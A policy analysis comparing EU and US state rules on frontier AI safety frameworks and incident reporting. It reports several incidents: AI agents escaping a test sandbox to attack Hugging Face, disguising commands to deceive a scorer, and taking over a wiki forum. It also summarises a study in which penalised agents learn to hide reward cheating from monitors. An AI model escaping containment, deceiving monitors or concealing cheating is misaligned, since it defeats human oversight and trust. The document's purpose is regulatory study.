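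Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings under which it would, along with the objections to them, and pays particular attention to the exception for scientific research and development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the same question in light of the Hugging Face attack and warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts in-house models.

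The Code helps somewhat, since a signatory's framework must take account of models the company is developing or using as well as those it sells. However, the full assessment and the Model Report are tied mainly to release. A company could run a powerful research model for a year without having to send a report on it. It might mention the model in its reports on other products, which must outline the company's plans for the next six months.

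### Two opposite objections

Companies complain that the Code is costly and unclear. Assessing a model costs a small developer almost as much as a large one, so the expense is hardest on newcomers. The Code lets smaller companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. It also lets a developer skip outside evaluation and some other work if its model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". But the developer has to know the reference model in detail, and few newcomers know a rival's model that well. The exemption therefore helps established developers most, because they can use their own earlier models. It is also rather generous to them, because a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been through the Code's assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

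The complaint about clarity has some merit. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives developers a checklist that would have been more useful in 2025.

Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the act is strongest on outside evaluation, which the act permits but doesn't require. CSIS reports that industry made this argument during the drafting, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A developer that objects can decline to sign and propose another way to show that its tests are sound. Non-signatories face extra scrutiny, which puts pressure on developers to sign, but a developer whose own tests are good should be able to defend them.

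The opposite objection is that the Code lets companies set their own limits. CSET agrees that developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but replies that they must do so in advance, which stops them from moving the limit when a model is ready and a deadline is close. This does constrain Alpha's sales team, but Alpha could still raise the limit to 30% before the next model. It would have to record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the AI Office, but the public might see only a summary.

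Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already loosened their published frameworks, but the Code still commits them to stop developing a model if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. OpenAI would also have trouble relying on its clause about rivals. It would have to show that a rival's carelessness made its own weaker safeguards "appropriate", and the Code defines that word by the risk, not by competitors' behavior.

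Fixed limits for each risk, set by the Commission, would answer both objections, because developers would know what they had to meet and couldn't choose something easier. But nobody yet knows whether 20% on a hacking test is the right limit, or whether the same test will still be useful in a year. Letting companies propose limits and making them give reasons is a sensible way to start, provided the AI Office has enough expert staff to reject bad reasons.

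### Whether developers changed their practice

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office says that most relevant developers signed the Code and were implementing it, and that the office held technical discussions with them "to improve their practices". The office gives no example of a practice that improved, and it has an interest in presenting the year as a success.

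CSIS cites 2025 research from Oxford that found a great deal of agreement between the Code and the safety frameworks companies had already published. A company could therefore have signed without changing much, so evidence that companies follow the Code is only weak evidence that it changed what they do. The Code is still of some use, because a company that has signed can't drop a practice as easily as before.

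The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. That figure is a useful baseline, but it doesn't cover what the companies did after the duties took effect.

The clearest public evidence from the period is discouraging. Anthropic weakened its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI ran its hacking tests without monitoring that summer. OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring rules in August 2026, the month the Commission gained its powers, but the attack on Hugging Face is a far more obvious cause. Better evidence may already exist, because signatories have to send the AI Office every new version of their frameworks with a list of what changed and why. The office could publish a summary of those changes without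 revealing company secrets.

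## State laws that hold developers to their own published safety plans

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer decides most of what goes into its framework, but it breaks the law if it then departs from the framework or misdescribes how well it is following it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a developer sends its full safety framework to officials, and the public may see only a summary.

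Suppose Alpha's published framework uses the limit from the European example, which allows sales only to vetted customers if a model breaks into a test network in at least 20% of attempts. A new model scores 22%, and Alpha releases it to everyone anyway. SB 53 doesn't mention test networks or a 20% limit, but the state's Attorney General can sue Alpha for failing to comply with its own framework. If Alpha also announces that it followed the framework, that false statement is a further violation. The same release would have been lawful if Alpha had set its limit at 30%.

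Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, California doesn't have to show that a broken promise misled anybody. Large developers must also publish a framework of some kind, so they can't avoid legal risk by promising nothing.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the law would not cover Alpha's model from the European example, which took 4.8 × 10²⁵. If Alpha doubled both the parameters and the training data, the next model would take 1.92 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would apply. The total includes later training that adapts or improves a model, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

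Only "large frontier developers" must publish a framework. These are companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. The revenue test exempts start-ups, and it also means that a well-funded company with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a framework.

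The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The act does not cover a model that regularly gives patients bad medical advice, however many patients it harms.

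Within those limits, the developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the internal arrangements that make staff follow the framework. It must also cover models that it uses only in-house, including the risk that one of them evades the company's oversight. SB 53 is clearer about in-house use than the EU's AI Act. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

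A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report includes facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

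The ban on false statements applies to what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For a large developer, it also covers statements about following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

Most of these duties require a developer only to describe its practices. For example, a developer must explain how it approaches the use of outside assessors, but the act doesn't require it to use any. A developer could arguably comply by explaining that it prefers its own staff.

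### How California dropped the audits

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association, he was concerned that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) found that later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047.

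In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom published its recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report describes its principles as rooted in an ethos of "trust but verify". The next month, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to put the group's advice into law.

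Legislators then removed much of the verification from the bill, as successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. One draft would have required every large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety plan. Legislators deleted that requirement, and later deleted the words "in specific detail" from the duty to describe what the plan contains, including how the company tests for catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

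Each deletion made the other more damaging, because outsiders could have partly checked a detailed plan without an auditor, and an auditor could have pointed out that a plan was too vague to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The campaign group also quotes Newsom as admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough". But in his signing statement he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

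### New York and Illinois

Two states have followed the blueprint closely. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes replaced the whole text with one much like California's. They also cut the penalties, which had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million. In the worked example, where a developer saved $8 million by skipping its tests, a $10 million penalty would have been enough to deter it if the state caught every offender, but a $1 million penalty would not.

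Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares the three laws. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Most of the Illinois entries come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the bill's final passage. The Illinois penalties and main dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which describes the signed law.

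| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
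| Report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Statement every two years, plus a share of the supervisor's costs | Statement and fee |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
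| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

The words "in detail" may matter more than anything else in New York's column. A company that merely assures readers it takes each subject seriously has a better chance of satisfying California's law than New York's. In New York, both the Attorney General and a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator enforce the duties. Large developers pay for the office, so it depends less on the state budget for the staff it needs to read the frameworks properly.

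*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that Illinois' audits check a developer against its own standards. An auditor who finds that a developer followed a weak safety plan will therefore have to report that it complied.

### Why a vague plan is easier to keep

Two frameworks from 2025 show how much wording can vary. Under xAI's August framework, a model could be deployed only if, in tests, it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's April framework required that, before release, a model with "High" capability have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

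If xAI released a model that answered 8% of those queries, the test result alone would show that xAI had broken its framework. To prove that OpenAI had broken its own framework, California would need experts to testify about what level of risk is sufficiently low, and OpenAI would bring experts who disagreed.

xAI's clause is more precise than OpenAI's, but not necessarily safer. A model that answers 4% of restricted queries passes xAI's test, but someone who tries 30 times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming that each attempt is independent. OpenAI might demand far more under its own clause, but nobody outside the company can tell, and it can change what it considers sufficient without rewording its framework.

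SB 53 gives companies a reason to prefer vague frameworks. Suppose Alpha thinks there is a one in ten chance that its next model will exceed the 20% limit. If its framework includes that limit, Alpha may have to choose between restricting the release and violating the framework. Promising only "appropriate safeguards" would leave it freer to decide how to release the model. Larger fines strengthen this incentive, so raising the maximum without also requiring detail could lead to worse frameworks.

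A company can also write exceptions into its plan. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises clauses in Meta's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks that made some safeguards depend on what rivals did, and argues that competing companies should not decide when to abandon a safeguard. Under SB 53, a developer that uses such an exception is still following its framework.

Developers also don't have to put every safety promise in the legal document. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 but wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Its promise to pause training, which it dropped in February 2026, was in the older policy. A second document lets a company announce ambitious aims with less legal risk, which may encourage it to announce more of them. But readers have to work out which promises are legally enforceable. The ban on false statements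 helps a little because it applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

Vague plans would be more dangerous if they also protected companies from being sued. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

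Supporters of these laws can reply that publication lets other people compare the plans. A researcher, or a bank choosing between two models, can ask why OpenAI gives no number and why xAI tolerates 1 dangerous answer in 20. Legislators can take the best clause they find and make it a minimum for all developers. SB 53 helps by making developers explain how they take account of industry best practice. A developer can still weaken its plan under the law, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

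Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* finds that much of the act writes into law practices that major companies already claim to follow, which puts competitors on an equal footing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both points are fair, but they support the laws as a way to bring weaker developers up to the level of the leaders, who may not have to do anything new. Comparing developers' plans will raise the minimum standard only if customers or legislators act on the results, and there was little sign of that in the first year.

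In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that one of California's early choices in implementing SB 53 is how specific a framework should be. They see the law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

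That purpose implies a minimum level of detail, because officials can't verify a claim unless they know what would make it false. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is too vague to verify. A framework could be detailed enough without fixing every number in advance. Alpha could name the tests it will run, say when it will run them and who will decide on the results, and promise to publish its pass mark before testing starts. An outsider could then check whether Alpha did each of these things, and Alpha could still adopt a better test next year. The Carnegie report may influence what California does, since one of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Two other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

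### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

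The request would partly fix the weakness in the current law. Every developer would have to monitor its models during tests, even if its framework didn't include that duty.

An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez suspected that OpenAI also wanted to protect its lead. OpenAI says its new safeguards needed substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing power, which smaller rivals may find harder to afford. If monitoring cost $50 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a developer that had just reached the $500 million threshold, but 0.25% of the revenue of one that earned $20 billion. OpenAI had already made monitoring compulsory for itself, so a law requiring it would have raised OpenAI's costs much less than those of a rival that had not.

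Suspicion of OpenAI's motives is reasonable, but it isn't a good argument against the rule. In the race example, Alpha also wants a law that makes Beta run its tests, and the public is better off if Alpha gets it. If California kept its revenue threshold for the new duty, companies below it would avoid the cost. A company above it that trains models capable of hacking other businesses ought to monitor those models, even if that takes a tenth of its revenue. OpenAI's motives would matter more if it had asked for something expensive that did little for safety, such as a licence that takes years to obtain.

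OpenAI has also endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). In December 2026, on the first day of their new session, California's legislators introduced several AI bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

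### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national rule in place of state laws. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, and SB 53, by its own terms, yields to any statute that does so. Two attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed by the spring of 2026 (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*).

After one failed attempt to block state AI laws, President Trump issued an executive order against them in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one pressures states by threatening them with Department of Justice lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband funding. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Colorado, Utah and Texas repealed or narrowed some of their AI legislation as a result, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead.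 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 states were passing more AI laws, though more targeted ones than before.

The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would hold back innovation and be especially hard on start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. This is a serious concern for a small company that sells hiring software in every state. The argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws, which have nearly the same definitions and duties and require a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can write one framework in enough detail for New York, have it audited for Illinois, and use it in California too. The burden would grow if more states passed laws with different rules. CSIS lists bills in Michigan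 and Massachusetts, but counts them as part of an emerging agreement on published safety frameworks.

The closest federal equivalent is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would apply the states' approach nationally and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Neither representative had formally introduced it by early December. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed her own framework in the autumn. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law will help only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

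The November elections improved the chances of a federal law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write that this could bring a national standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. The president could still veto a bill, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to favour a light-touch law.

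A federal law could do things that states can't do well, such as testing models with the help of classified information, but its requirements can still be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement's strength would be limited by the centre's capacity to keep up with the companies.

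A federal law that overrides state laws would be worthwhile if it required specific plans and funded people to check them, but not if it only copied SB 53 and stopped states from adding to it. The second kind of law could end Illinois's audits before the first one takes place in 2028.

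## Duties to report incidents

A developer can break its published safety plan without anyone outside the company finding out. Some laws therefore require developers to report incidents to an authority, meaning cases where a system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm. The authority can then investigate, warn other developers, or spot a pattern across several companies. But it only hears about events that the law defines as incidents, and California decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the definition in SB 53.

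### The rules side by side

The table compares SB 53 with the EU's Code of Practice. AGORA reproduces the text of SB 53, and the Code appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every developer of a frontier model | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What they report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | "Serious incidents" to which their model led, directly or indirectly |
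| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Emergencies | 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury; the report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police | No separate rule |
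| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response; later an analysis of causes |
| Follow-up | Optional | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Near misses | Not covered | Only where they form part of a pattern connected to a serious incident |

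The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories. The AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but a developer that hasn't signed the Code can argue about what that phrase means. New York and Illinois will generally give developers 72 hours to report.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require someone to have already been harmed. A developer that learned its model was about to cause a death would therefore often have no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

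California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so the Code's five days would have ended on 25 July and California's 15 days, had they applied, on 4 August. OpenAI had told the public by 21 July. A shorter deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure, because all the delay came before the discovery. Legislators could make the deadline run from when a developer should have noticed the incident. A company would then gain no time by leaving its monitors off, but the authority would have to prove what a competent developer would have seen.

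Few people are allowed to read the incident reports that companies file. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, and it or the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain them through records requests. Even the versions that legislators receive may omit whatever the company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). The act doesn't require the office to investigate an incident or to warn other developers about it.

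From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report contains very little, as it may, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious went wrong or whether nothing met the definition. In the EU, confidentiality rules protect incident reports, and the summaries the Code asks companies to publish cover their frameworks and Model Reports but not incidents.

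### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The act defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

1. Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this "results in death or bodily injury". OpenAI's agents took code and passwords. Nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights, or that anyone was injured.
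2. There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct was of the right kind, an unsupervised cyberattack, but it came nowhere near the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the second half of the definition rules the attack out.
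4. A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The fourth definition requires no injury, and the attack comes much closer to meeting it than Snow's answer suggests. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts the groups examined. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read those transcripts, so disguising the commands was at least an attempt to deceive the developer.

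California's AI law excludes evaluations only in its fourth definition, and only those meant to bring out deception. The exclusion doesn't cover ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, because it was meant to bring out hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* incorrectly reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

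The last condition is the main obstacle, because California would have to show that the deception itself demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A reasonable official could decide either way. OpenAI had strong reason to prefer the narrower reading, and under SB 53 the developer decides first whether an incident qualifies.

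The gap was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack.

### The same attack under European rules

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm says the act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. The list doesn't include cyberattacks, although the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. A developer could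 argue that the Code can't make something a serious incident if the act doesn't.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such incidents at all. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more.

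The vagueness has already affected another case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on "RubyGems", a more recently discovered security incident. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

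### Wording that would have caught it

The simplest fix to SB 53 would be to delete "causing death or bodily injury" from the third definition, so that any loss of control of a frontier model had to be reported. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and the more than 80 occasions on which, California alleges, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents during tests. It might also cover an agent that carries on for a minute after its user tells it to stop. The act doesn't define loss of control, so each company would decide for itself what counted.

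A better rule would describe the event. It might require a developer to report any case in which its model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system without a person telling it to. This would cover the incidents at Hugging Face and at the three outside organisations that an Anthropic model got into. It would not cover a criminal who uses a model to hack a bank, because a person gave the instruction, so legislators would need a separate rule for misuse.

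This wording would still cover some trivial cases. For example, a coding agent might find a password in a file, use it to log in to a supplier's server and read one page. Businesses now run huge numbers of agents, and a developer will never hear about most such episodes. Legislators could limit the duty to cases where the model ran its own code on the other system or read private data, both of which happened at Hugging Face.

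The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible, since the state would learn nothing about AI from the theft of a staff laptop. But a rule that covered only attacks by a company's models would leave out ordinary attacks on the company.

Neither wording would have produced a report in time to prevent the attack. To require a report in time, the law would have to cover near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If developers had to report any case of a model getting past a containment measure within 15 days, the report would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the breach. The rule would need an exception for containment tests, and it would generate far more reports than the others.

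Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The act requires a yearly review of three definitions, which determine the models and companies it covers. The definition of a critical safety incident isn't among them, so the legislature will have to revisit it on its own initiative.

### Why companies keep quiet

Suppose agents belonging to Alpha, the developer in the earlier examples, break into a small firm's server and the firm doesn't notice. Alpha thinks news of the attack would cost it $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that there is a 10% chance someone else will expose it. If Alpha reports the attack and the news gets out, it loses $30 million. If it says nothing, it loses $3 million on average, plus a tenth of any fine for failing to report. The fine would have to exceed $270 million for reporting to be cheaper, but the maximum under SB 53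 is $1 million per violation.

Now suppose the authority keeps the report confidential and promises not to penalise Alpha for its contents. The cost of reporting might fall to $2 million, mostly staff time. Alpha would then report even if there were no fine.

Neither California nor the EU offers that much. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests, but its reporting rules include no protection from penalties, and the Attorney General, who enforces the act, may handle the reports. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the AI Office can still use the facts in a report to open a case. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by lawyers at act legal, compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, and says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in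 practice.

Companies that look hardest for failures are at a reputational disadvantage. When KQED covered the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Customers had no way to tell whether the others had had no failures, had weaker monitoring, or had decided to say nothing. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

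The benefits of a report also go mostly to others. If Alpha explains how its agents got out of a closed test environment, Beta can fix the same flaw in its own environment, and the public is safer. Alpha has already fixed its flaw, so it gains almost nothing from reporting it. This is the same externality as in the testing example.

At least one company appears to have kept an incident quiet in 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents took over an obscure German wiki forum and used it as a message board. The public learned of this from journalists in September, by which time the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

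### Penalties, rewards and concealment

AI systems in training can face a similar choice between admitting a problem and hiding it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an AI agent that learns from rewards and is given some impossible tasks. On each task, the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that the task is impossible. The developer then starts to penalize cheating by withholding the reward whenever a monitor catches it.

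Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point, cheating costs 0.05 and hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. On an impossible task, the average payoffs after the penalty are

open cheating: 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05

hidden cheating: 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60

giving up: 0.

The agent therefore learns to hide its cheating. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, so the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. With these numbers, the penalty alone removes hidden cheating only if the monitor catches more than 90% of it. A heavier penalty alone doesn't solve the problem, because it also increases the advantage of hidden cheating over open cheating.

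The developer could instead reward the agent for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible. Here any reward above 0.60 makes reporting the best choice if the agent knows the task is impossible. The developer also has to check a sample of the reports, or the agent may start calling difficult tasks impossible.

Hochberg then simulated a neural network that learns all its tasks together. When the reward for reports and the penalty for cheating began at the same time, reports had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with a simple training method and in every run with Adam, a widely used one. When the reward for honest reports began at the start of training and the penalty came later, nearly all the runs avoided the problem.

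The comparison of payoffs applies fairly well to companies. Alpha also weighs the consequences of reporting an incident against those of hiding it and the chance of getting caught, and a bigger fine does little to deter hiding if the authority rarely finds hidden incidents. Hochberg also concludes that developers should report incidents and near misses to an independent body, including how long they took to notice the problem and whether they removed its cause or merely penalised the behaviour.

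The finding about order applies much less well to companies. The simulated network failed to learn to report because most of its tasks were solvable, and on those a false report earned less reward than honest work. Training on them made it less likely to report on any task. A company doesn't learn through thousands of repetitions, and its lawyers can read about a penalty before it takes effect. Hochberg cautions that nobody has yet tested whether the conditions apply to training real language models, let alone to firms. American pilots also faced punishment for decades before they had any protection for reporting their mistakes, and they still began to report in large numbers.

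### Reporting in aviation, medicine and automated driving

In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

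The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), America's aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares anything. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. The table compares this scheme with American reporting in hospitals and automated driving.

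| | Aviation near misses | Hospitals | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Varies by state; hospitals also run internal systems | Compulsory for manufacturers and operators since 2021 |
| Volume | About 100,000 reports a year | Internal systems captured about 14% of harmful events | 522 crashes in roughly the first ten months |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes identities | Federal law keeps many safety reports out of lawsuits | The regulator publishes the data, minus business secrets |
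| Protection from penalty | Usually, for unintentional violations | Limited | None |
| Near misses | Yes | Often | No, only crashes |
| Independent investigator | Yes, for accidents | No national one | Yes, for selected crashes |

California already partly separates receiving incident reports from enforcement, since one office receives the reports and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits. In the EU, the AI Office does both, an arrangement that pilots distrusted in aviation.

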